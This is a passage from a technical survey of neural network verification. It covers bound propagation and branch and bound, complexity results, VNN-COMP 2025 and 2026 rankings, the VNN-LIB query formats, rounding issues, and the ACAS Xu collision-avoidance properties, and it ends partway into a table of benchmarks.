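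*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, proves that for any continuous function, some neural network approximates it as closely as desired and has interval bounds as close as desired to the function's true range. Once we fix the regions and the required accuracy, we can therefore find a network that interval arithmetic verifies. This is consistent with the result above, because if the network is fixed first, someone can still choose a specification that interval arithmetic cannot prove. The theorem also does not guarantee that the network is small or that training will find it.

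Both theorems concern a single pass of interval arithmetic over each region. Splitting the regions can prove properties that a single pass fails to prove, but it requires more computation.

### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

When its bounds do not settle a property, Neurify splits on a ReLU neuron whose input could be either positive or at most zero, and checks the two cases separately. It gives each case's sign condition to the linear solver as an extra constraint. Because the sign is fixed, neither case needs a relaxation for that neuron. Neurify starts with the neurons whose outputs have the greatest effect on the result.

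The number of cases can still double with each split, but the total depends on the number of undecided ReLUs, not the number of pixels. In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues observe that only a small proportion of most networks' ReLUs are undecided over a given region. They found Neurify 20 times faster than ReluVal on average. They still split inputs for changes in an image's brightness, because a single number controls all the pixels in that case.

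This approach, called branch and bound, divides a problem into cases and uses bounds to eliminate those in which the property certainly holds. The leading current verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear bound propagation, which carries linear bounds through the network much as Neurify does. The tool is named after two further improvements.

The α refers to adjustable slopes. For a ReLU that may be on or off, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU's graph, so Neurify's choice of slope is only one of many. In the widened steering example, a lower line with slope α gives

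output ≥ α(2x + 3y) − (x + y).

Neurify's slope of 0.975 gives a minimum of −0.975. With α = ½, the right-hand side becomes ½y, whose minimum of −0.5 is the true minimum of the output. A real network may have thousands of slopes, and α,β-CROWN adjusts them together by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves them in the direction that improves the bound.

The β refers to a way of using the sign conditions from earlier splits. Suppose that we split the widened example and consider the case 2x + 3y ≤ 0, where the output is −(x + y). The minimum of this formula over the whole box is −16, at (9, 7), but that input does not belong to this case. Since 2x + 3y is never positive here, adding a positive multiple of it can only lower the formula. The minimum over the whole box of

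−(x + y) + β(2x + 3y)

is therefore still a valid lower bound for this case, whatever positive β we choose. With β = ½, the formula is again ½y and the bound improves from −16 to −0.5. The verifier can thus use the sign condition without calling a linear solver for every case. This suits graphics processors (GPUs), which can bound many cases at once.

In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN's developers say that it also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron values. They say it can also split on nonlinear functions other than ReLU and, for smaller networks, pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which represents each on-or-off choice as a variable that must be 0 or 1.

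### Worst-case difficulty

No refinement of these methods removes the underlying difficulty. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete, by showing that a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU evaluates this clause:

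1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The result is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if not. Adding the results for n clauses gives n exactly when all of them are satisfied.

However, a verifier's inputs range over whole intervals, and setting every variable to ½ would also give n. Katz and colleagues add neurons to exclude such values. The formula printed in their paper does not do this, because at ½ it outputs 0, which the accompanying condition allows. But the repair is easy. The function

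x − ReLU(2x − 1)

is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. If we subtract this function of every variable from the clause total, the final output g reaches n only at a genuine solution and otherwise stays below it.

The output-interval property "g stays below n", which has one output and one limit, therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The same network can also express the puzzle as a question about unchanged-label robustness. Class 1 has the constant score n, class 2 has the score g, and the reference input sets every variable to ½. The network labels this input class 1. With a radius of ½, the ball around it contains every combination of values from 0 to 1, so unchanged-label robustness holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A method that could quickly check every instance of either property would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

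*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) compares the two kinds of property. For ReLU networks and L-infinity balls, deciding whether a property of either kind holds is co-NP-complete. This is the counterpart of NP-completeness for questions where a "no" answer has a short certificate. Wurm's certificate lists which ReLUs are on and which output condition fails. A computer can then check in polynomial time whether an input matches both, because with every ReLU fixed, the network and the conditions are all linear. Using the counterexample itself as the certificate would be less convenient, because one would first have to show that its coordinates can be written briefly.

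Wurm also shows that bounded-change and Lipschitz robustness are co-NP-complete in this setting, so worst-case complexity is no reason to prefer one kind of property over the other. However, this classification doesn't distinguish checking one bound from checking nine margins, and it is a poor guide to how long a typical network takes to verify. For networks with no nonlinear functions, both kinds of property can be checked in polynomial time.

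For ReLU networks, checking that every input in the ball gets a named class and checking that they all get the same class can each be converted into the other in polynomial time. Wurm notes that the two problems may differ in difficulty if a computer can't determine which class scores highest at the reference input. This may happen when a network uses exponentials, because a computer may be unable to calculate its scores exactly.

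### Rankings from the verification competition

The annual verification competition provides the broadest comparison of how well tools work in practice, which worst-case results do not show. A team led by Huan Zhang has won every edition since 2021 with α,β-CROWN or its predecessors. Wyllie (2024) reported the team's fourth consecutive win in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, and α,β-CROWN came first again in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 places below are from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The 2026 places and scores, which the organisers presented on 24 July 2026, are for the main track.

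| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 2,279 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,814 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,726 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,150 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,056 |
| Bright | – | 7 | 1,001 |
| n2v | – | 8 | 985 |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | 665 |
| ACT | – | 10 | 650 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 489 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | 451 |
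| Agate | – | 13 | 0 |

The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points, and the others receive a proportional share. The main track has 24 benchmarks, so the maximum total is 2,400. The totals favor tools that support many kinds of network. Bright, for example, entered only 11 benchmarks but averaged 91 points on them. The totals also combine interval and label properties, so readers cannot tell from them which tool is best for either kind. Agate's score of zero is largely due to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

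Vibecheck, a new entry, finished less than 3% behind the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It too combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU. The older tool nnenum, from the same university group, came eleventh.

SuperSimple, a baseline verifier that never splits, gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. Konstantin Kaulen designed it to search for counterexamples with gradients, then try linear bounds with and without adjustable slopes. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and some benchmarks exclude properties that simple bounds can prove. On one image benchmark that excludes them, SuperSimple found all 33 of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples but none of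 its 127 proofs.

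## How the two kinds of property are written for a verifier

Many verifiers read a property from a text file in the VNN-LIB format. The file lists conditions on the network's inputs and outputs, in a syntax borrowed from SMT-LIB, an older language for logic problems. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes version 1.0 of the format. The network comes in a separate file, usually in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained networks.

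### Describing the counterexample

Kaulen and colleagues explain that a VNN-LIB file in the annual verification competition describes a counterexample to the property. The verifier looks for an input that meets every condition in the file. If one exists, the query is satisfiable and the property is false. If the verifier shows that none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the property is proved. A query therefore keeps the property's condition on the inputs but negates its condition on the outputs.

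Take the greenhouse classifier at temperatures from 17 to 21 °C. Its input is X_0, and its scores for "cold", "mild" and "hot" are Y_0, Y_1 and Y_2. This query asks whether the score for "hot" stays within [−8, −2]:

```
(assert (>= X_0 17.0))
(assert (<= X_0 21.0))
(assert (or (< Y_2 -8.0) (> Y_2 -2.0)))
```

The last line requires a score below −8 or above −2. The true range is [−7, −3], so no temperature meets all three conditions and the property holds. To ask whether every temperature in the region gets the label "mild", we change only the last line:

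```
(assert (or (>= Y_0 Y_1) (>= Y_2 Y_1)))
```

This describes an input for which "cold" or "hot" scores at least as high as "mild". Again, no such input exists, because "mild" leads by at least 1. The comparison here is non-strict because a tie between labels counts as a failure, whereas the one for the interval property is strict because an output may equal its bound.

Both queries need the "or". A verifier must satisfy all the assert lines at once, so putting the two alternatives on separate lines would join them with "and". No number is both below −8 and above −2, so every network would pass. The same mistake in the label query would require a temperature to be both at most 16 °C and at least 24 °C, and the classifier would appear to output "mild" everywhere.

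If a property file states the desired behaviour but the verifier reads it as a violation, the verifier can report correct outputs as violations. Demarchi and colleagues give the example of a cruise-control network whose suggested acceleration must lie between −3 and 1, and they write this condition as the desired behaviour. A competition verifier given the same condition would search for an input that produces an acceleration in that range, and would probably find one at once and report a violation.

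### Counting the alternatives

The two kinds of property produce different lists of alternatives:

| Required behaviour | What a counterexample must do | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| One output is at most b | Exceed b | 1 |
| One output stays in [a, b] | Fall below a or exceed b | 2 |
| Each of m outputs stays in its own interval | Leave any one of the intervals | 2m |
| Class c wins among K classes | Give another class a score at least as high as that of c | K − 1 |

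Each alternative in an interval query compares an output with a constant, and the number of alternatives depends on how many outputs have limits. A robustness query compares two outputs in each alternative and has one alternative for each class other than the original label. Two of the 2025 competition's image benchmarks have 100 and 200 classes, so their robustness queries have 99 and 199 alternatives.

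An alternative can also contain several conditions. The greenhouse fan had to run at 150 to 400 rpm or 450 to 750 rpm, so a counterexample is a speed below 150, above 750, or both above 400 and below 450. The competition's format allows a list of alternatives, each of which may join several conditions with "and".

Some verifiers do not accept "or", so each alternative has to be a separate query. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, the documentation of a tool that generates queries from a more readable language, notes that one property often has to become many queries. The property holds only if all of these queries are unsatisfiable.

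MathWorks' verification library for MATLAB has a separate function for each kind of property. For unchanged-label robustness, *verifyNetworkRobustness* takes a network, the lower and upper bounds of an input region, and a label. It checks each competing class and returns "verified", "violated" or "unproven". For output-interval properties, *estimateNetworkOutputBounds* takes the network and the region but no required interval. It returns a lower and an upper bound for each output, and the user compares them with the limits. If the bounds extend past the limits, the result is inconclusive, because the bounds may be loose and the function does not look for a counterexample.

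A user can check a limit on an output by rewriting it as a condition on the label. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* does this for a score that must not fall below −1500. It appends a layer with two outputs, the score plus 1500 and a constant zero, and then uses the robustness function to check whether the first output is always larger.

### What version 1.0 could not express

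In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) criticise version 1.0 for allowing only one network, with a single input array and a single output array. Version 1.0 lacked an exact grammar, so verifiers came to accept incompatible variants of the language. It also did not define mathematically what a query means, so nobody could prove that a verifier or a translation tool handled queries correctly.

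Users worked around these limits by changing the network, for example when a bound depended on the input. The networks in the LinearizeNN benchmark have an added connection that carries the inputs through to the output for this reason. The greenhouse heater's bound of ½(30 − t), discussed earlier, needs the same kind of connection.

The ml4acopf benchmark, also described by Kaulen and colleagues, uses networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. The property requires the predictions to nearly satisfy the grid's physical constraints, some of which involve sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the benchmark's creators added a second component to the network that computes how much the predictions violate the constraints. The query then needs only simple limits on that component's outputs, but the verifier has to handle sines and cosines inside the network.

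Properties that compare two runs of a network were also hard to express. For example, a network that estimates how many database records match a request should never give a lower estimate for a larger input. Stating this requires two inputs and two outputs of the same network. Users merged two copies into one larger network, much as Athavale and colleagues did to compare labels and confidences. Roy and colleagues object that a verifier given the merged network cannot reuse bounds from one copy for the other, and that the file being verified is no longer the one that runs in practice.

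These rebuilt networks compute the original function exactly, apart from rounding, but some benchmark networks do not. Some database indexes use a first network to choose which of several others will answer a request, and this switch did not fit the standard form. The NN4Sys benchmark instead uses one larger network trained to do the whole job. A proof about this replacement does not carry over to the original index, because the two may give different answers.

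### What version 2.0 adds

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published its formal account in May 2026. A query now begins with a version number and a declaration of each network, including the type and shape of its inputs and outputs. The conditions follow, and they can mix inputs and outputs freely. If X is the heater's temperature and Y its power, a violation of the varying limit takes one line:

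```
(assert (> Y[0] (* 0.5 (- 30.0 X[0]))))
```

A query can also declare the same network twice. After the version number, the following asks whether the heater's power ever changes by more than 1 kW per degree between 10 and 30 °C:

```
(declare-network heater
  (declare-input A real [1])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network heater2
  (equal-to heater)
  (declare-input C real [1])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
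(assert (>= C[0] 10.0))
(assert (<= A[0] 30.0))
(assert (>= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (or (> (- B[0] D[0]) (- A[0] C[0]))
            (> (- D[0] B[0]) (- A[0] C[0]))))
```

A is the higher of the two temperatures, and the last condition covers power that rises or falls too steeply. The query is unsatisfiable for the original heater, whose power changes by at most ½ kW per degree, and satisfiable for the heater that switches off abruptly at 20 °C. This property is Lipschitz robustness, which Kessler and colleagues could not state directly for their verifier.

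The equal-to line indicates that both declarations refer to the same file, so the verifier can reuse bounds. A similar line marks two networks as having the same structure but different weights, as when an engineer retrains a network or stores its weights with fewer digits and wants to know whether its behaviour has changed. Queries can also refer to the outputs of hidden layers, so a property can cover only inputs that produce a certain hidden-layer output, or can limit that output itself.

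In version 2.0, the language still offers only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so ml4acopf would still need its extra component. Verifiers do not have to support the whole language. The standard lets each tool report which features it accepts, so a tool limited to single networks can reject the heater query above.

The formal semantics defines a query as the question of whether some choice of inputs satisfies every condition. Roy and colleagues also wrote the standard in Agda, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, to make sure its definitions are consistent with each other.

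### Numerical precision

In version 2.0, whoever writes a query must choose a numeric type. A type such as float32 means the query is about the 32-bit arithmetic in which many networks run. The type "real", used in the heater query, lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. Roy and colleagues included it because many existing verifiers work this way, and they accept that the result may be wrong for the network as it actually runs.

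Choosing float32 does not fully determine what a query means. The standard defines that meaning only once someone supplies an exact meaning for the network file, and ONNX has no formal semantics of its own. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes that ONNX files omit implementation details that affect rounding, so it examines networks written as C programs, where more of the arithmetic is explicit.

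The study tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such programs, from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew the correct verdict for each program in advance, in some cases because they had tried every possible 32-bit input. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one network layer at a time. Checking the code that actually runs is the right aim, but these tools are far from replacing verifiers that assume exact arithmetic.

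The 2025 competition ran into rounding when its organisers checked counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the results twice. Under the first rule, a counterexample had to violate the property when the organisers ran it themselves. Under the second, it could miss by up to 10⁻⁶. The table counts incorrect results in the regular track, which may include missing counterexamples:

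| Tool | Incorrect, zero tolerance | Incorrect, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

A more lenient rule for counterexamples produced more errors because an accepted counterexample shows that every tool that claimed a proof was wrong. All 433 additional errors were claims that a property holds, and the strict rule had counted them as correct. The number of counterexamples credited to each tool did not change, so the strict rule must have given credit for contradictory answers. On SoundnessBench, where all 50 properties are false by design, it credited α,β-CROWN with 50 counterexamples, but also CORA with 18 proofs and NeuralSAT with 12.

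Most of the additional errors are weak evidence about rounding inside proofs. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and local search, accounts for 382 of them. Its developer describes its claims that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV's 19 errors all come from a benchmark of image classifiers with 100 classes, where it claimed 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN only 100. NNV's errors probably came from a statistical method that its developers use on larger networks and that offers only probabilistic guarantees. NNV came first on that benchmark under the strict rule and last under the lenient one.

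The lenient rule can err in the other direction. If an output must be at most 9 and its true maximum is 8.9999995, the property holds, but the rule counts the input that produces this maximum as a violation. The effect of a fixed tolerance also depends on the size of the output. Near 0.01, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 10⁻⁹ apart, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ spans roughly a thousand of them. Near 100, they are about 8 × 10⁻⁶ apart, so the tolerance is smaller than the gap between them.

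Rounding can change a verdict only when an output lies very close to a bound, or when two scores are nearly tied, however large those scores are. The greenhouse heater never draws more than 8 kW, so no plausible rounding error could push it over a limit of 9 kW, but even a tiny one could push it over a limit of exactly 8 kW.

A user can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger property. If rounding changes each output by at most η and the exact outputs stay within [a + η, b − η], the computed outputs stay within [a, b]. As with the 2δ rule for bounded change, the computed label cannot change if every exact margin is greater than 2η. Both conditions are ordinary queries with shifted constants. It is hard to find a reliable η, which depends on the hardware and on the order in which the program adds numbers. MathWorks warns in the documentation for its robustness function that accumulated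 rounding errors can, in rare cases, put an output outside the computed bounds.

Rounding error especially affects comparisons between two runs, because nearly equal inputs usually give nearly equal outputs. One example from the floating-point study is SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which takes less computation than the S-shaped sigmoid functions it commonly replaces. In exact arithmetic it never decreases. In 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The true increase between these inputs is about 10⁻⁸, while neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.94 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding turns the increase into a decrease. A proof that a network's output never decreases in exact arithmetic guarantees only that the computed output never falls by more than 2η.

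## Both kinds of property on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Researchers have written score limits, requirements about the advice and local robustness tests for the ACAS Xu networks, which makes a direct comparison possible.

### Forty-five networks with five scores each

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. It advises an aircraft (the ownship) whether to turn away from another (the intruder). One design stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which was worryingly large for certified avionics hardware. Katz and colleagues studied a prototype that replaces the table with 45 networks needing less than 3 MB in total. Earlier certification work relied on tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

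Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder in feet, the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second. Angles are in radians and run counterclockwise, so a positive θ means the intruder is to the left. The choice of network depends on the previous advisory, which has five possibilities, and the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine possible values from 0 to 100 seconds. For example, the network N₃,₃ applies after a "weak right" advisory when τ is 5 seconds.

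Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and produces five scores. One is for "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The others are for weak turns of 1.5° per second and strong turns of 3° per second, to the left or right. The lowest score wins, so a competitor's margin here is its own score minus the winner's.

### Fifteen properties, one of them a score limit

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and Wang and colleagues added five when they tested ReluVal. The table sorts them by output condition, counting ties as failures.

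| Required behaviour | Properties | What a counterexample must do |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1500 | 1 | Push that score above 1500 |
| "Clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 2 | Give it a score at least as high as all four others |
| A named advisory does not win | 3 and 4 ("clear of conflict"), 7 (either strong turn) | Give a forbidden advisory a score at least as low as all four others |
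| One of two named advisories wins | 8 ("clear of conflict" or "weak left") | Let a third advisory match or beat both |
| One advisory beats one other | 11 ("strong right" beats "clear of conflict") | Reverse or tie that comparison |
| A named advisory wins | 5 and 14 ("strong right"), 9 and 15 ("strong left"), 6, 10, 12 and 13 ("clear of conflict") | Let any other advisory match or beat it |

Only property 1, from Katz and colleagues, is an output-interval property in the plain sense. ReluVal supports arbitrary output intervals, but all five properties that Wang and colleagues added for ACAS Xu compare scores.

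Katz and colleagues also used single-score limits in a speed test. They chose eight questions of the form "can this score reach at least c?" on two of the networks, all with the answer yes. Reluplex answered each in 93 seconds or less. The other solvers had four hours per question. The optimiser Gurobi answered three, and among the general-purpose logic solvers, Yices and MathSat answered two each and CVC4 and Z3 answered none.

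### Three requirements for a distant, slow intruder

Properties 1, 2 and 12 share one input region. The intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 10.6 miles) and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the ownship flies at at least 1,145 feet per second. Both angles can take any value. The invented scores below show how the three output conditions differ for the same situation.

| Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 12 |
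|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 1000 | 1100 | 1200 | 1300 | holds | fails | fails |
| 1400 | 1000 | 1500 | 1600 | 1700 | holds | holds | fails |
| 1600 | 1700 | 1800 | 1900 | 2000 | fails | holds | holds |

Property 1 does not determine the advice, because it does not constrain the other four scores. Property 2 guarantees only that some other advisory scores worse than "clear of conflict", so the aircraft may still receive an instruction to turn. Property 12 determines the advice. It also implies property 2, because the lowest of five scores cannot be the highest unless all five are equal.

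Property 1 holds on all 45 networks. Reluplex proved it on 41 and timed out on four, and ReluVal later proved it on those four.

Property 2 fails on most of the 36 networks that follow a turn advisory. Katz and colleagues tested it only on these networks, and reported violations on 35 and a proof on one. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) reports an exact analysis in which the property holds on N₃,₃. Wang and colleagues argue that two of the 35 violations, on N₄,₂ and N₅,₃, came from rounding error and that these networks satisfy the property. However, *UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists Marabou results that again show 35 violations. The property therefore fails on 33 networks, where the violations are undisputed, and possibly on two more.

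On those 33 networks, property 1 is proved but property 2 is violated in the same region. Each network has at least one input there for which "clear of conflict" scores no more than 1500 and is still the worst of the five advisories. The score limit does not show that the network ranks flying straight on below every turn, even with the intruder more than ten miles away.

Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may advise another turn even when the intruder is far off. The verifier had therefore found a mismatch between the expected behaviour and the design. By contrast, the counterexample to property 8 on N₂,₉ showed that the network disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had also revealed this disagreement, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining.

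Any network that violates property 2 also violates property 12. Wang and colleagues tested property 12 only on N₃,₃, and they report that ReluVal proved it there in 0.1 seconds. That proof also establishes property 2 on N₃,₃. Reluplex took 463 seconds for its only proof of property 2.

### The limit of 1500 in benchmark files

Anyone who opens the competition's file for property 1 will find a limit of about 3.991 instead of 1500. The networks work with rescaled numbers. To convert a score, we subtract a mean of about 7.519 and divide by a range of about 373.950:

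(1500 − 7.519) / 373.950 ≈ 3.991.

The inputs have their own means and ranges, which explain the odd-looking distance in properties 1, 2 and 12:

(55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 0.6.

Likewise, the limit on the ownship's speed becomes 0.45 and the limit on the intruder's speed becomes −0.45. The region's limits were evidently first chosen as round numbers on the networks' scale.

Leaving the limit at 1500 in the rescaled file would allow an original score of about 561,000, and almost any network would pass. The output conditions of the other fourteen properties do not have this problem. All five scores are rescaled with the same mean and range, so their order does not change, and only the input ranges need converting.

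### Correct advice and unchanged advice

Property 5 concerns an intruder 250 to 400 feet away, slightly to the left and flying in almost the opposite direction to the ownship. The ownship flies at 100 to 400 feet per second and the intruder at no more than 400. The property requires N₁,₁ to advise "strong right" throughout this region. A network that always advised "weak left" there would have unchanged-label robustness at every reference input whose ball lies inside the region, but it would fail property 5.

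Properties 3 and 4 concern an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead. They forbid "clear of conflict" but allow any turn, so a network could switch from "strong left" to "strong right" in the middle of the region and still satisfy them. Unchanged-label robustness would fail at a reference input next to the switch, even though both turns may be safe.

The limits in an advisory property describe a type of encounter, and some properties cover far more than the surroundings of one data point. Property 7 includes every direction, distances from 0 to 60,760 feet and ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second. Property 5 describes a narrower type of encounter, with wide ranges for the two speeds but narrow ranges for the other inputs, including a heading range of only 0.005 radians.

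The choice of network is part of the specification too. Katz and colleagues left N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ out of properties 3 and 4. These networks apply when at least 60 seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation, so "clear of conflict" may be reasonable even with an intruder straight ahead. Liang and colleagues list both properties as false on all three. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verification competition still checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. A verifier that finds a violation on one of the added networks is correct, but the violation need not be a fault in the collision-avoidance system.

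### Local robustness tests on the same networks

Katz and colleagues also tested unchanged-label robustness on one ACAS Xu network. They picked five arbitrary inputs and five L-infinity radii: 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. Three of the inputs kept their advisory at every radius. The other two kept it up to 0.025 but not at 0.05 or above, for a total of 19 proofs and 6 violations. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at the smallest radius and about four hours at the largest.

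The radii presumably refer to the rescaled inputs, since a single number would make little sense for feet, radians and speeds together. If so, a radius of 0.1 lets the distance vary by about 6,000 feet either way, each angle by 36° and the ownship's speed by 110 feet per second. That ball is wider than property 5's region in distance and both angles. Unlike the advisory properties, these tests take their target from the network's own output, so the 19 proofs do not show that the advice is right.

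Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) criticise this kind of test in their follow-up, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, because someone has to choose an acceptable radius for each input. An input deep inside a region of "clear of conflict" should tolerate larger changes than one near the boundary with "weak left". They prefer bounded-change robustness, which also makes sense close to a boundary. On one ACAS Xu network they fixed the radius at 0.018 and required every score to change by less than 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03. Of the 15 combinations of input and limit, 12 held. One input failed at 0.01 and 0.02 and passed at 0.03, but that proof took over ten hours, or two and a half when split among five machines.

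A limit of 0.03 guarantees that the advice stays the same only where the winner leads by at least 0.06, and Katz and colleagues do not report the leads. They wanted to compare every pair of nearby inputs in a region, which needs no reference inputs, but Reluplex could do this only for networks with a few dozen neurons. The ACAS Xu networks have 300.

*DeepSafe* (2017) describes a compromise between local tests and hand-written specifications. The method groups inputs whose correct labels are known, splitting each group until all its members share a label. It then defines a ball around the group's centre, with a radius equal to the members' average distance from the centre, and uses Reluplex to check whether the network gives the shared label throughout the ball. This assumes that the correct label stays the same between the known inputs, which is doubtful near a boundary. The method therefore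 ignores sparse groups, and domain experts judge the violations.

A yes-or-no test also gives the same result whether one input in a million changes the advice or half of them do. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) reports bounds on the probability of each advisory around 25 reference inputs for N₁,₁. The reference inputs were random because the networks' training data is not public. Distance and angle to the intruder could vary by up to 5% of their full ranges. The 125 calculations took 21 seconds each on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

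### Reluplex and ReluVal compared

Wang and colleagues ran both verifiers on all fifteen properties. The table gives total times for six of them, with "more than" marking those on which Reluplex reached a time limit.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | more than 5.1 days | 4.1 hours |
| 2 | 34 | 34.3 hours | 32.6 hours |
| 5 | 1 | 6.4 hours | 217 seconds |
| 7 | 1 | more than 24 hours | 2.6 hours |
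| 11 | 1 | 73 minutes | 28 seconds |
| 12 | 1 | 43 minutes | 0.1 seconds |

Wang and colleagues report an average speedup of 200 times, but the speedup on individual properties ranges from almost none on property 2 to 24,580 times on property 12. In total time over all fifteen properties, ReluVal was at least 8.5 times as fast. Part of this gain comes from using several processor cores, which suits ReluVal because it splits the input region into pieces that can be checked independently.

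Properties 1 and 2 share an input region, so their verification times can be used to compare the two kinds of output condition. Per network, ReluVal needed about ten times as long for the ranking in property 2 as for the score limit in property 1, while Reluplex needed at least 2.7 times as long for the score limit as for the ranking. This is probably because property 1 is true for every network and property 2 is false for most. Reluplex can stop as soon as it finds a violation, whereas ReluVal has to keep splitting the input region until one of its sample points happens to be a violation.

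Properties 5 and 11 can be compared more directly because they share an input region and a network. Property 5 requires "strong right" to score better than all four other advisories, while property 11 requires it to score better than only "clear of conflict". Property 11 was about eight times faster to check with ReluVal and about five times faster with Reluplex, but a proof of property 5 also proves property 11.

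Properties 2 and 8 have counterexamples, so the paper's statement that ReluVal gives formal guarantees for all fifteen properties does not mean that all fifteen hold. Liang and colleagues also list property 7 as false on N₁,₉, so ReluVal probably found a counterexample in the 2.6 hours it spent on that property.

Property 2 has only 34 networks in this table because Wang and colleagues removed N₄,₂ and N₅,₃, the two with disputed counterexamples. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculates if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. Running the network once on the reported input would expose a false counterexample.

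These times are now mainly of historical interest. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per instance, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists many ACAS Xu proofs that took most tools less than 30 seconds.

### A region split at 6,402 feet

ReluVal can also divide the input region of a false property into safe and violating parts. In one test, the property required N₄,₁ to advise "strong right" for an intruder 400 to 10,000 feet away. The other four inputs were fixed, with the intruder slightly to the left, on a nearly opposite heading, and both aircraft flying at 10 feet per second. ReluVal split this range of distances into 262,144 pieces, proved the property from 400 to about 6,402 feet, and found violations from there to 10,000 feet.

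This is more informative than a single counterexample because it shows a designer where the guarantee ends. Beyond 6,402 feet, it shows only that each small piece contains at least one violation, not that every distance gives one. The safe part need not be a single block. In another test on N₄,₁, with the intruder 400 feet away and its angle varying from −0.2 to 0 radians, the violations fell into two bands with a safe band between them.

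Wang and colleagues call the range beyond 6,402 feet "adversarial". The word here means only that the output violates the stated condition. It doesn't refer to a slightly altered reference input, since there is no reference input and the region spans 9,600 feet. The output may not even be bad advice, because two aircraft 6,402 feet apart and closing at about 20 feet per second are more than five minutes from meeting. The network may well be right to stop advising a strong turn at that distance, in which case the property is too strict.

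## Where output bounds come from and what a proof of them is worth

Someone has to choose the numbers in every output-interval property. A verifier takes them as given, so a correct proof is worth little if they are badly chosen. In the 2025 verification competition, benchmark creators explained what they wanted to prove, which shows how people choose these numbers in practice.

### The competition's benchmarks, sorted by output condition

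Kaulen and colleagues list 25 scored benchmarks and reproduce descriptions of 22. The table sorts these 22 by what their properties constrain.

| Properties constrain | Benchmarks | Number |
|---|---|---|
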